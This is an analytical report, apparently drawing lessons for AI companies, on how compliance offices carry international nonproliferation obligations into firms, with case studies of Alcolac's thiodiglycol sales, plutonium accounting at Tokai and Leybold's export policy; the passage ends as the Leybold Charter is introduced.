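# Corporate compliance offices as carriers of international obligations, and what they could do inside AI companies

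## How an international rule reaches a company

A compliance office makes sure that a company follows outside rules. Banks, chemical producers, arms makers, freight carriers and chip designers have one, under varying names, and in a small exporting firm it may be half of one person's job. Much of the work concerns ordinary domestic law, but some of it carries out duties that governments owe one another. For example, a state that has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare certain activities of its chemical industry, and it can do so only if someone at each plant totals the quantities of the relevant chemicals.

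A treaty or a binding resolution of the UN Security Council can place a duty on a state, which lawyers call an international obligation. These texts seldom mention companies. The obligation reaches a company's employees through a statute, a licensing agency and the company's own written procedures, and it can fail at any of these steps. The employees also work for a company that may lose money by obeying. Staff at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, could one day be in that position. No treaty limits such training, so the evidence on how well company staff uphold an international limit has to come from older industries.

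### From the Security Council to the sales desk

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 is a useful example of how an international rule reaches a company, because it binds every state but concerns what private parties do. The Fourth Freedom Forum's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation and the United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* traces the resolution's adoption to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to the exposure, in February 2004, of the nuclear black market run by the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan. The Council adopted it two months later under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council impose binding duties.

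The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* requires all states to pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors from making, acquiring or trafficking in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also keep "appropriate effective" controls on exports and trans-shipment, check end users, and punish violations. The controls must cover financing and transport, so they affect banks and carriers as well as manufacturers. The Council makes these duties binding with the verb "decides". The resolution mentions industry by name only in a later paragraph, which uses the weaker "calls upon" to urge states to inform companies of their obligations under those laws.

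The Council did not define "appropriate effective", and the World Trade Organization (WTO) notes that the resolution does not prescribe which export controls a state should adopt. The Council defined "related materials" as items covered by relevant treaties and multilateral arrangements, or included on national control lists, rather than writing its own list of goods. Much of the binding resolution's practical content therefore comes from non-binding documents.

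The next step takes place at the national level. In the United States, Congress has directed the executive to enforce export controls through regulations, lists of controlled items, lists of foreign persons and "requirements for compliance" (statutory text from govinfo, the government's publishing site). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the detailed Export Administration Regulations and decides on licences. The government then relies on exporters' due diligence to help protect national security, according to an older edition of the department's *Compliance Guidelines*.

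This chain describes legal authority, not historical cause, since American export controls are decades older than Resolution 1540. The resolution matters more in states that had no such law, and progress there has been slow. Twenty-two years after the resolution was adopted, UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter of the UN's disarmament office, reports that six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) have enacted national export-control legislation.

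The Council supervises states lightly. It set up a committee to examine what they report, but the committee cannot inspect companies. By March 2026, 157 states had named a national contact point, and the committee had only recently published its first technical guide on export controls, which is voluntary. The committee's group of experts had only six of the nine members it should have, according to Security Council Report (2026), an organisation that follows the Council's work. The experts sometimes hear from people who apply the rules in companies. In March 2026, Aaron Dunne, who heads the trade-law office of the freight company DHL, told them how DHL screens shipments, customers and vendors against UN, US and EU sanctions lists.

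A political arrangement differs from a treaty in how it binds governments, but it reaches companies in almost the same way. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which 33 states founded in 1996, coordinates controls on conventional arms and on dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. György Molnár, the head of its secretariat, told a conference in August 2026 that it has 42 members and updates its two control lists every year (Molnár, *General Debate Statement*). Its decisions are "politically binding", to use the WTO's phrase, so a member that ignores one breaks a promise to other governments but does not violate a treaty. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement, each state alone decides whether to allow or refuse a transfer, and the plenary acts by consensus.

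Once a legislature or agency copies a Wassenaar entry into law, however, a company can no longer choose whether to follow it. The EU's dual-use list incorporates the lists of four such regimes (Bauer, Brockmann and colleagues, 2017, *Challenges and Good Practices in the Implementation of the EU's Arms*), and the EU regulation applies directly in every member state. An exporter who ignores a listed entry commits an offence.

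According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Russia recently used the consensus rule to block several additions to the Wassenaar lists, and a growing number of states, as well as the EU, adopted controls on the items anyway. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) describes the European Commission's September 2025 update, which added quantum technology, chip-making equipment and advanced computing circuits to the EU list. Such controls are unilateral, meaning that one state or bloc adopts them on its own authority, even when their purpose is international. They can also bind companies elsewhere. Bauer and colleagues list American re-export controls among the rules that EU-based firms have to follow.

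The clerk who processes an order sees a code on a list with a licence requirement beside it, whatever the source of the rule, but some rules are harder for a government to remove than others. A government can quickly repeal a control it adopted on its own. If it drops an entry agreed under the Wassenaar Arrangement, it loses some standing with the other members. If it abolished its export controls altogether, it would breach a duty under Chapter VII of the UN Charter.

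### One order through a compliance programme

An internal compliance programme is the set of written procedures, staff, training, checks and audits by which a company applies export-control or sanctions law. Eubelius' *European recommendation on internal compliance programmes for dual-use trade controls* (2019) summarises the recommendation the European Commission adopted in July 2019 on what such a programme should contain. The Croatian Foreign Ministry lists the recommendation's seven elements: management commitment, organisation and resources, training, transaction screening, audits and corrective action, recordkeeping, and security. The American counterpart this report follows, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Management & Compliance Program Audit Module* (2011), is a checklist of yes-or-no questions for exporters that is older and more detailed than the European recommendation.

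Suppose an American manufacturer receives an order for forty pressure gauges from a trading company abroad, which says they are for a food-packaging line. The gauges have corrosion-resistant nickel-alloy sensors. Chip factories use such gauges, and so do uranium-enrichment plants, where the gas would corrode ordinary ones.

The checklist includes a signed statement from senior executives that the company will make no sale that breaks the regulations, with the name of a person whom staff can contact about a doubtful order. It also includes the question of whether the programme has enough time, money and people. This question is more telling, because a statement is easy to make and an outsider learns little from it.

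Next, an engineer classifies the gauge by comparing its materials, range and accuracy with the Commerce Control List, and finds that it falls under an entry for pressure transducers that the United States controls for nuclear reasons. A matrix then shows whether exporting items under that entry to the destination requires a licence. If the engineer misclassifies the gauge as ordinary equipment, it may never reach the licensing desk.

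Then staff screen the buyer, its principals and the end user against the government's lists, including the Denied Persons List (people barred from taking part in exports), the Entity List (foreign parties who need a licence for goods that others may buy without one) and the Treasury's list of sanctioned persons. Under the checklist, they screen when the order arrives and again when it ships, and they recheck the backlog whenever a new list comes out. Screening catches only names that a government already knows, so a trading company registered last month will pass.

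For that reason the checklist also includes questions about end use and diversion, the passing of goods from a permitted buyer to a forbidden one. A packaging line has little need for corrosion-resistant gauges this accurate, and the buyer has declined installation and maintenance. Both are classic red flags, but neither is proof. Software can't settle the matter, so an employee has to decide whether the buyer's explanation is good enough.

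If she decides to put the order on hold, whether it stays there depends on stop authority, the power of a named employee to halt a sale without a business manager's consent. The 2011 checklist includes items on whether a hold function exists and whether an administrator signs off at high-risk points, but it does not cover what happens when the sales director objects. According to Steptoe's *EU Issues Guidance on Internal Compliance Programs for Dual Use Trade Controls*, the European guidance goes further and recommends that whoever makes the final decision to ship work in the legal department rather than in sales.

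American law on arms exports goes further. A company that applies for a licence must have an "empowered official", an employee with independent authority to inquire into any aspect of a proposed export, verify its legality, and refuse to sign the application "without prejudice or other adverse recourse". This wording appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) and was unchanged in the text that CustomsMobile, a site that republishes customs rules, checked in February 2026. The rule is a rare attempt to protect an employee's independence by law. It does not cover the gauges, which fall under Commerce Department regulations that create no equivalent post. Even for arms, the protection is limited because the employer still sets the official's salary and writes her job description.

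If the hold stays in place, the officer may ask for more documents, refuse the order, or apply for a licence and let the government decide. Congress has stated in the licensing provisions on govinfo that licence decisions should generally come within 30 days, which is a long time for a sales team near the end of a quarter.

The remaining parts of the programme are training, record-keeping and audits. Training taught the salesperson to pass the order on instead of booking it; the trade journal WorldECR (2022) advises that it be specific to each job and start when an employee joins. Records show who ran each check, on what date and against which version of the list. WorldECR gave a retention period of five years, but the Treasury has since doubled its own requirement for sanctions records to ten. In an audit, reviewers interview staff at every level and compare the written procedure with what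 people do, which is the part of the 2011 checklist most likely to reveal problems.

If the audit finds that the company earlier sold twenty such gauges to the same buyer without a licence, the company cannot repair or service them without permission, because it may not knowingly go ahead with a transaction connected to a violation. It must also decide whether to report itself. American regulators treat voluntary disclosure as a reason for a lower penalty, which gives the compliance officer an argument for reporting if the board would prefer silence.

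Compliance programmes are expensive. Bauer and colleagues, who gathered information from compliance officers, industry associations and licensing authorities in 15 European countries, mention the cost of staff, of training well beyond the compliance team, and of screening software. They write that companies pay because they expect faster licences, a smaller risk of an illegal export and a better reputation with customers and investors. When the EU offered easier licensing and customs treatment to firms with a programme, far fewer took up the offer than officials had hoped.

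### Why anyone complies

Scholars of international law have argued for decades about why states follow rules that no world police force enforces. Three of their explanations, all originally about governments, also apply to companies.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes set out the managerial theory in *On Compliance* (1993) and the book *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They argue that states generally tend to comply because reassessing whether each rule serves their interests takes considerable effort, governments mostly sign treaties that suit them, and officials feel bound by a rule once it is law. Violations come mainly from ambiguous texts, weak administrative capacity and the time it takes to change an economy or a bureaucracy. They therefore recommend better information, help with capacity, and patient discussion of what the rule means. They consider sanctions burdensome to use and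 seldom worthwhile.

Under this theory, the compliance officer in the gauge example is a translator. If the shipment goes wrong, the likely reasons are that nobody understood the list entry or that one person had four hundred orders to check. The UN's practice under Resolution 1540, with its reference guide, workshops and contact points, is almost entirely managerial. Bauer and colleagues' findings also fit the theory, since their respondents complained of vague rules, difficult classification and too few resources. But the respondents were mostly compliance staff, industry associations and officials, who are more likely to report confusion about the rules than temptation to break them.

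George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom criticized the managerial theory in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that high compliance may mean only that treaties require little. They measured an agreement's depth by how far it moves a state from what it would have done without it. A deeper agreement brings larger gains to everyone but also makes cheating more profitable, so it needs heavier punishment to hold. We can therefore learn almost nothing about how states would treat a deep treaty from the fact that they keep shallow ones without enforcement.

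The standard economic model of deterrence applies the same idea to a firm. Let *g* be the profit from a forbidden sale, *p* the chance that the authorities discover it, and *F* the loss that follows discovery. A company that cares only about money breaks the rule when *g* is greater than *p* × *F*. If the sale would earn $2 million in profit and the chance of discovery is one in twenty, the penalty has to exceed $40 million before refusing is more profitable. On this view, a compliance officer has only as much influence as the threat of prosecution gives her. She will win the argument over forty gauges, where little profit is at stake, so her record will look excellent until a big customer wants a forbidden sale. The low uptake of the EU's incentives fits this theory, since firms that saw no clear gain did not take them up. However, Bauer and colleagues blame confusion about the benefits,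 which is the managerial explanation.

Harold Hongju Koh, an American international lawyer, gave the third answer in *Transnational Legal Process* (1996) and *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* (1997). When officials, companies, courts and campaigners interact, they have to interpret the rule. With repetition, their interpretation becomes part of domestic law and routine, until people follow it as their own. Koh calls this last stage internalization. In later work he included the standard procedures of bureaucracies among the means of internalization, because an agency finds it troublesome to break a rule once it has built its routines around it.

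In a company, the compliance office is the place to look for that process. Koh's theory implies that its staff can change what colleagues regard as normal through hundreds of small rulings on orders like this one, and that the habit will outlast the pressure that created it. If the government stopped checking, a firm that fits Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's account would soon ship the gauges, while a firm that had internalized the rule would go on refusing, at least for a time. In quiet years, outsiders can't tell these two firms apart, or distinguish either from a third whose manuals and training sessions have never changed a sale.

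### Companies without a state behind them

Jay Butler's *The Corporate Keepers of International Law*, published in the *American Journal of International Law* in 2020, shifts the question from states to firms. Butler restates the orthodox position that international duties reach a company only as far as states have written them into domestic law. He then describes businesses, which he calls keepers, that followed an international rule although no state had required them to. DHL's screening is a recent, related practice. The company applies one central policy in more than 220 countries and territories, so it checks against UN, US and EU lists even in places with no export-control statute of their own. Its motives are surely mixed, since DHL is a German group with a large American business and has every reason to fear both legal systems.

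Kishanthi Parella's *International Law in the Boardroom* (2023) calls the orthodox route the "state pathway" and examines what happens when it fails. Her leading example is climate change. On the orthodox view, American companies should have dropped the Paris Agreement's goals when the United States withdrew under President Trump, but many of the large companies she studied did not. Across her three subjects (climate, human rights and the UN's development goals), she found companies assigning oversight to board committees, hiring directors with relevant expertise, tying executives' pay to progress and training suppliers. She argues that they did this to manage risk, keep stakeholders content and advance their own strategy. Enforcement came from investors, proxy advisers (firms that recommend how shareholders should vote), campaigners and other companies.

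Parella's evidence comes largely from the charters, securities filings, sustainability reports and similar documents of about twenty very large companies. These documents are good evidence that an office or policy exists, but weaker evidence of what the company gives up for it. She finds the uptake uneven, and expects compliance to be strong where both the company and the issue are visible and to weaken as either becomes less visible.

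That prediction is discouraging for export control. Nobody outside the firm sees a refused order, and shareholders don't vote on a sale of forty gauges. In each of the reasons Parella identifies, obeying the rule does the company some good, even if only to its reputation. Butler and Parella show that a firm can follow international law without a government compelling it. They leave open what the firm does when the sale is large, the buyer's papers are almost in order, a competitor is ready to ship, and the only person objecting is an employee whose salary the sale would help to pay.

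## Treaty reporting inside chemical plants and a Japanese plutonium plant

Alcolac International, a chemical manufacturer in Baltimore, agreed to a sale of that kind in 1987. The company made thiodiglycol, a solvent for textile dyes and inks, and sold it under the brand name Kromfax. Thiodiglycol is also the main ingredient of mustard gas. Iran and Iraq were at war, and agents for both countries were looking for the chemical.

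No treaty yet required chemical plants to report what they made, but American export law already covered the substance. According to Iran Watch's *Iran Chemical Milestones*, the United States began controlling exports of eight chemical-weapon ingredients to Iran, Iraq and Syria in July 1987. Alcolac's staff therefore had a rule to follow, and their case shows how they handled it when no outsider routinely checked their figures.

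### Alcolac before the treaty

The order that led to Alcolac's conviction was for 120 tons and came from Colimex, a small West German pharmaceutical company. Diaz (2011), in *Aziz v. Alcolac*, an appeals ruling in a suit by Kurdish victims of Iraqi gas, described it as about ten times larger than any previous order Alcolac had received. He also wrote that Customs and State Department officials had specifically warned the company about the export restrictions. Neither point is a finding of fact, because at that stage of a lawsuit a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true.

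The shipping documents also contained warning signs, which the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Got Water, Not Nerve Gas Ingredient* lists. The drums were going to a firm in Singapore that turned out to be only an office. A broker in Cologne was to be told when they arrived, though a buyer in Singapore had no obvious need for a broker there. The shipment was marked "house to house", so the drums would stay in their containers at the port and attract less scrutiny. Alcolac had only a general licence, which was enough for Canada or Western Europe but not for Singapore.

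Customs agents noticed this in April 1988 because they were looking for a Maryland maker of thiodiglycol. They let the shipment leave Baltimore, then siphoned the chemical out of the 430 drums in Norfolk, Virginia, and refilled them with water. The drums went on through Singapore and Karachi to a ship bound for the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas. Two earlier Colimex shipments, totaling 90 tons, had already gone through intact, according to JTA's *U.S. Firms Linked to Shipment of Lethal Chemicals to Mideast*.

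Evidence inside the company pointed to the export manager, whose telexes with the Colimex representative, Peter Walaschek, showed efforts to hide the destination. Through her lawyer, she declined to comment. A Customs agent found no sign that she or the company had earned anything unusual from the deal. The agent's superior doubted that a sale of this size could have bypassed the executives. A vice president denied that Alcolac knew the chemical was bound for the Persian Gulf, but conceded that "we should have known it must have gone somewhere else".

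Alcolac pleaded guilty in February 1989 to one count of violating the Export Administration Act. The Iranian orders had brought in more than $350,000, and the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Probers Charge 2 in Sale of Poison Gas Ingredient* reported that the plea agreement limited the fine to $100,000. Alcolac's profit on the orders is not public. If it was at least a third of the sale price, it would have exceeded the fine, and the sales would have been profitable under the deterrence formula in the previous section even though the company was caught.

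The sales that reached Iraq were larger. According to the Kurdish plaintiffs, Alcolac's managers met representatives of a new customer, Nu Kraft Mercantile of Brooklyn, in November 1987. The visitors allegedly said that Nu Kraft was a shell company with no assets, which its owners had created to buy thiodiglycol for shipment to Europe and then "elsewhere". They allegedly said it would want three to six million pounds a year, and even the lower figure is twelve times the Colimex order. One of the visitors was Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader whom a court in the Netherlands convicted in 2005 of complicity in war crimes. Alcolac delivered more than a million pounds to Nu Kraft, and prosecutors never charged the company over these sales.

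In *Brief of Appellee*, Alcolac's lawyers, Greenblatt, Marzen and colleagues (2010), replied that all this amounted to a large sale of a dual-use chemical to a new customer. They cited an internal memorandum requiring staff to have "some knowledge of the planned use" and the buyer to fill in a form and obtain an export licence. They also pointed to a warning against diversion printed on Alcolac's invoice to Nu Kraft. According to Iraq's 1998 declaration to UN inspectors, which they cited too, Alcolac asked for an end-user certificate after the third shipment, received one from Liberia, rejected it and stopped the fourth.

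If that is right, somebody at Alcolac had the authority to stop shipments and eventually used it. But the plaintiffs in a Texas suit used the company's invoices to count four shipments totalling 599 tons (*Appellant's Brief Alarcon v. Alcolac* (2014)), and Diaz's ruling also describes four deliveries reaching Iraq. Even by the company's account, the question about end use came after hundreds of tons had shipped. A district court dismissed the Kurdish plaintiffs' suit in June 2010, and the appeals court upheld the dismissal. One of the two statutes they sued under does not cover corporations, and under the other they had not alleged facts showing that Alcolac meant to help Iraq attack the Kurds. Neither court decided what the staff knew.

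The safety director understood the chemistry. When Exxon, a customer, asked whether one of its processes might accidentally produce mustard gas, he wrote back with a formula and some precautions. The court papers do not show him reviewing orders.

*TESI© Software* (2024), from the American laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, describes a tool now offered to chemical sellers that would bring these signs together. It connects a firm's product, customer, sales and shipping databases and flags unusual orders, unverified customers and odd routes before the sale. Tucker (2008), in *Trafficking Networks for Chemical Weapons Precursors*, judged that smugglers' methods had not changed fundamentally since the 1980s, so the flags are probably the right ones. But if the plaintiffs' account is accurate, Alcolac's managers heard the most alarming facts in person, and the software would have added little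 except a record that somebody knew.

Such a record would have mattered because the company kept most of the evidence, and the Texas plaintiffs allege that Alcolac destroyed documents. Investigators searched the company's plant, a Western Union warehouse in St. Louis and, with West German help, Colimex's offices in Cologne. An Alcolac employee could not hide a telex if Western Union and the buyer also had copies.

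### The reporting officer's year

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, chemical plants must report to their governments every year. The governments then report to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which sends inspectors. The treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains the weapons and their closest ingredients, which have few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry uses in moderate amounts, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk. Thiodiglycol is in part B of Schedule 2.

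The person who does the reporting at a plant is often an environmental or safety manager with other duties, who must first find out whether the plant has any listed chemicals. This can be hard because purchasing records use trade names. A drum labelled Kromfax is thiodiglycol, and a drum of dye carrier from another supplier may be 40 percent thiodiglycol. The reliable method is to search safety data sheets for the CAS number, a code that identifies one chemical whatever its name (111-48-8 for thiodiglycol). States have agreed that a mixture containing 30 percent or less of a part B chemical does not have to be counted.

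Customs forms are often vaguer than safety data sheets. Alcolac's invoice to Nu Kraft described the cargo as a "Textile Additive". The Stimson Center's *Strengthening Global Customs to Prevent Chemical Diversion* argues that customs declarations should be required to include CAS numbers, which would let officials compare what one country reports exporting with what another reports importing.

The officer then has to add up quantities using the treaty's definitions. "Production" means forming the chemical through a reaction, "consumption" means converting it into another chemical, and "processing" means a physical step, such as mixing, that leaves it chemically unchanged. For example, blending thiodiglycol into an ink is processing, while reacting it into a plastic is consumption.

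Suppose an ink plant begins the year with 0.9 tonnes in its tank, buys 5.3 tonnes and ends with 1.2, so it has used 5 tonnes. The officer should get the same total from the batch sheets, which record how much went into each lot of ink. If the batch sheets add up to only 4.6 tonnes, 400 kilograms are unaccounted for, and the cause may be a leak, a bad gauge, a forgotten batch or a theft.

Thresholds in Part VII of the treaty's Verification Annex determine whether anyone outside the plant hears about the 5 tonnes. They apply to the amount a plant produces, processes or consumes in a year.

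| Schedule 2 chemical | Plant must be declared above | Routine inspection possible above |
|---|---|---|
| BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Other part A chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Part B chemicals, including thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |

At 5 tonnes, the ink plant must file a declaration but need not expect routine inspection. A plant counts as over a limit if it exceeded that limit in any of the previous three calendar years or expects to exceed it in the next. If the ink plant used 12 tonnes in 2024 and 5 tonnes a year since, inspectors may still come until the end of 2027. The limits apply to each plant separately, so on the treaty's wording two plants on one site that use 0.8 tonnes each have nothing to declare.

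These limits are generous for a chemical that can be made into mustard gas. American prosecutors in the Alcolac case estimated that 90 tons of thiodiglycol would make about 90 tons of mustard gas. At that ratio, the ink plant handles enough thiodiglycol each year to make about 5 tonnes, and the treaty relies on the plant to report accurately. The negotiators accepted this because thiodiglycol has many legitimate uses and a stricter rule would have brought inspectors to small dye and ink shops.

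The officer has two main filing deadlines each year. In the United States, data on the past year are due by the end of February and plans for the coming year by the end of September. These dates fall before the government's own deadlines, since it must send the OPCW the past year's data within 90 days of the year's end and its plants' plans at least 60 days before the new year begins. The form covers the plant's location and main activities, the chemical's name and CAS number, the amounts, and the purpose, including whether the plant used the chemical on site, sold it within the country or exported it, and to which states. If the plant later decides to do more than it planned, the government has to notify the OPCW at least five days before the extra work begins.

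The United States ratified the treaty in April 1997, but the Commerce Department did not publish its reporting rules until the last days of 1999. For more than two years, the country had an international obligation that no plant employee had instructions to carry out.

### Inspectors and trade secrets

A plant that uses more than 10 tonnes of thiodiglycol should expect an OPCW inspection. The OPCW gives the government at least 48 hours' notice before inspectors reach the site. A Schedule 2 inspection lasts up to 96 hours, and a site can receive no more than two a year. The inspectors check whether the declared quantities are right, whether the plant is making any Schedule 1 chemical, and whether Schedule 2 material has gone to a forbidden use.

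The reporting officer usually spends the days of an inspection finding what the inspectors ask for. The inspectors may look at the areas where feed chemicals are delivered and stored, the pipes that carry them, the outside of reaction vessels, the control equipment and the waste treatment. They may also ask for purchase records, batch sheets and shipping papers to follow the material from the gate to the finished product. A false consumption figure would therefore need matching false entries in records that purchasing, production and dispatch staff keep for their own purposes, and one officer couldn't keep that up alone for long.

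Chemical companies worried instead that inspectors would learn their recipes. The treaty has a separate annex on confidentiality, and inspectors may request only the information they need. Before the first visit ends, or soon after, the OPCW and the government normally negotiate a facility agreement that sets which areas and records are open in later inspections. Staff can cover equipment unrelated to the declared chemical. If inspectors analyse a sample, they can run their software in a "blinded" mode that reports only whether the sample matches a listed chemical, which keeps the rest of the formula hidden.

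These protections spared the officer from having to choose between the government's demands and the research director's. But they also weaken inspections by limiting what an inspector can notice by chance.

It is hard to tell how honestly plants report. An April 2024 copy of the Bureau of Industry and Security's list of *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* violations contains one case, against Geomet Technologies in 2011, while the case numbers for export violations on the same page run as high as E2938. American plants may report almost perfectly, but Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect good compliance with such a shallow duty, since filing a form costs an ink maker very little and loses it no customers. The number of cases also depends on how hard the bureau looks for violations.

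The Alcolac case shows where the reporting system is weak. Alcolac's Baltimore plant would have exceeded both thresholds many times over, and inspectors would have had the right to see the Colimex and Nu Kraft papers. That right alone might have worried the managers. But the annual form would have listed the Colimex sale as an export to Singapore, and the Nu Kraft sale as an export to Switzerland or a domestic sale to a trader. Neither entry would have pointed to Iran or Iraq. The data for 1988 would have reached The Hague in 1989, after Iraq had used the gas.

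The reporting officer can accurately count the chemicals that enter and leave the plant, but finding out where they go is the job of the export-control officer, who checks orders for red flags and holds suspicious shipments. Since 2000 the Chemical Weapons Convention has banned transfers of Schedule 2 chemicals to or from states that have not joined, so she can refuse shipments to a few destinations without arguing about the buyer's motives.

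### Counting plutonium

Nuclear plants have a stricter system because so little of the material is needed for a weapon. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The agency's basic unit is the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium that is 8 kilograms, which allows for material lost in manufacturing.

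The operator's accountants do the ink maker's sum to a much higher standard. They take the opening stock, add receipts, subtract shipments and subtract the closing stock. The remainder is called "material unaccounted for". Suppose that a plant starts the year with 150 kilograms of plutonium, receives 1,000, ships 980 and counts 165 at the end:

150 + 1,000 − 980 − 165 = 5 kilograms unaccounted for.

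In a real plant the answer is almost never zero, because the accountants measure liquids in tanks, powders in cans and residues in pipes, and each measurement is slightly off. The IAEA's long-standing benchmark for a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel is an error of about 1 percent of the amount handled. On 1,000 kilograms that is 10 kilograms, more than a significant quantity. The 5 missing kilograms in the example could therefore be a theft or just measurement error, and it is impossible to tell which from the arithmetic alone.

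If we treat the 10 kilograms as one standard deviation, an alarm set to go off falsely only 5 percent of the time will sound at an apparent loss of about 16.5 kilograms. If somebody steals 8 kilograms over the year, it will sound about one time in five. A theft would have to reach around 33 kilograms, enough for four weapons, for the alarm to have a 95 percent chance of catching it. A plant would need to cut its error to roughly a quarter of 1 percent for the annual balance to reliably detect the loss of a single significant quantity.

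Balancing the plutonium accounts every month helps, since 8 kilograms stolen in one month would stand out against a throughput of 83. A thief could still take two-thirds of a kilogram each month. Random errors partly cancel over twelve months, so the yearly total would have an error of about 3 kilograms and would probably reveal the loss of 8. But the error from a scale that always reads slightly high would not cancel, and would build up to the same 10 kilograms. A proper count also requires emptying the equipment, which stops production. The IAEA therefore supplements the operator's accounts with cameras, seals and its own samples.

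Anyone who proposes to count the computation used for AI training faces a similar question of how large an error the count can tolerate.

Japan's reprocessing plant at Tokai, north-east of Tokyo, shows how such errors build up over decades. In January 2003 the Japanese government disclosed that the plant had separated about 206 kilograms less plutonium over 25 years than the reactor operators' figures implied, a shortfall of about 3 percent. The weak point was the figure for plutonium arriving at the plant, which reactor operators calculate from how long the fuel burned because nobody can weigh the plutonium inside a spent fuel rod. A few months later officials attributed most of the gap to plutonium in waste and to radioactive decay, and the remaining 59 kilograms or so to errors in the calculations. That explanation is reasonable, but no one could check it against the original fuel, because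 the plant had dissolved it.

### Seventy kilograms in the glove boxes

A neighbouring plant at Tokai had already had a different problem, with its closing stock. The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility opened in 1988 and was run by a state body, the Power Reactor and Nuclear Fuel Development Corporation (PNC). It mixed plutonium and uranium oxide powders and pressed them into fuel for experimental reactors. Machines did the work inside sealed glove boxes, where fine powder settled on surfaces and in corners and filters, and stayed there when each batch moved on. The industry calls this residue "hold-up".

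Hold-up is plutonium that is still in the plant, so it belongs in the closing stock, but staff cannot weigh it without dismantling the equipment. PNC estimated the amount using detectors that counted neutrons through the glove-box walls, and entered the estimate in its books. By 1994 the estimate had reached about 70 kilograms, close to nine significant quantities. If the detectors were accurate to within 15 percent, which would be respectable for this kind of measurement, the uncertainty was more than 10 kilograms.

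The Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington group that campaigned against civilian use of plutonium, made the figure public in May 1994 and presented it as a discrepancy that safeguards could not resolve. The IAEA answered that the plutonium was not missing, because PNC had declared it as hold-up and it remained under safeguards.

Both descriptions fit the facts. The accountants had hidden nothing from the agency, whose inspectors knew the plutonium was building up. But a declared estimate is weaker evidence than a weighed can, and if an insider had removed a few kilograms, the loss could have gone undetected within the margin of error on the rest. PNC therefore had to recover the powder and measure it, not just explain the 70 kilograms.

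Over more than two years, PNC removed old glove boxes, recovered powder from them and installed new equipment that trapped less. In November 1996 it announced that it had brought the amount below 10 kilograms, which could still be more than one significant quantity. The Institute, a determined critic of the programme, put the cost at about $100 million, but the work would have been expensive even at a fraction of that.

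PNC's accountants could not have hidden the 70 kilograms, because the reprocessing plant next door had recorded what it sent them, the reactors had recorded the fuel they received, and the IAEA had reports on both. Any plutonium that entered the building and did not leave had to appear in the books as either stock or material unaccounted for. The ink maker's officer faces no such check. Her supplier reports its domestic sales by type of buyer, without customers' names, so the OPCW cannot compare her 5 tonnes with anyone else's figure.

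The accountants at Tokai could have chosen the more flattering explanation, that plutonium powder was stuck in the machines rather than lost. For several years nobody opened the machines to test that explanation, and the amount of stuck powder grew while the plant went on making fuel. An accountant could record the higher figure at every stocktaking, but PNC's managers decided whether to interrupt production and open the glove boxes.

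## Leybold: a company policy stricter than export law

In the early 1990s, managers at Leybold AG, a German maker of vacuum pumps and furnaces, decided to turn down certain sales even when German law allowed them. The fullest accounts come from David Albright, an American analyst of nuclear proliferation. *Building a Corporate Nonproliferation Ethic* (Albright and Gray 1993) described the policy shortly after a visit to Leybold's headquarters in Hanau. *Creation of Leybold's Internal Compliance System* (Albright 2002) added Leybold's order forms and an internal memorandum. Both accounts rely heavily on what Leybold officials told the visitors.

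### Welders for Iraq

The centrifuges that enrich uranium spin in a vacuum, and vacuum furnaces can melt uranium metal without exposing it to air. Ordinary factories also use vacuum equipment. During the 1970s and 1980s, Leybold sold to nuclear programmes in Iraq, Pakistan and South Africa that IAEA inspectors did not oversee.

The best-documented sales are three electron-beam welders that went to Iraq in the 1980s. After the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors linked two of them, both made in Germany, to Iraq's secret centrifuge programme. One had been used at a research centre near Baghdad. The other was still in its packing at an unfinished centrifuge factory, because the embargo that followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait had held up some of its parts. Leybold's American subsidiary exported the third in 1988, and the inspectors linked it to Iraq's missile or general military work.

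It is less clear what Leybold's staff knew. The inspectors first thought that the two German welding machines had fixtures made specially for centrifuge rotors, which would have been hard to explain as innocent. Leybold replied that they were standard fixtures for tubes, and the inspectors came to find this plausible. In 1993, Albright and Gray reported the company's position that its staff had known too little to be suspicious. They also noted that two Iraqi weapons officials had hidden their purpose when they visited Leybold in 1982.

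Albright's later account is harsher. He cites an Iraqi negotiator's trip report from the mid-1980s as proof that Leybold officials knew a foundry under discussion would make uranium metal for weapons. Iraq did not buy the foundry. Leybold denied that its officials had knowingly supplied a weapons programme, and investigations in Germany and the United States led to no successful prosecution. The company did concede that its workplace climate had discouraged employees from checking where orders ended up.

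That climate was common in the trade. exportcontrols.info's *Key Elements of an Effective Export Control System* summarises interviews by Albright's institute with businessmen and experts involved in illegal exports. The interviewees had convinced themselves that the equipment was for civilian use, that the sale would save jobs, or that a competitor would make it anyway, and few seem to have acted out of greed alone. Some Germans insisted that they had been working for a university in Baghdad, although they had met military officials on their visits.

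### The Charter and the order forms

In October 1990, Leybold appointed a new management team under Horst Heidsieck, its chairman and chief executive. It dismissed some staff, including one very senior official. In May 1991 it created a Corporate Export Controls Office, first headed by Bernhard Herkert, and in March 1992 the board announced a set of principles called the Leybold Charter.

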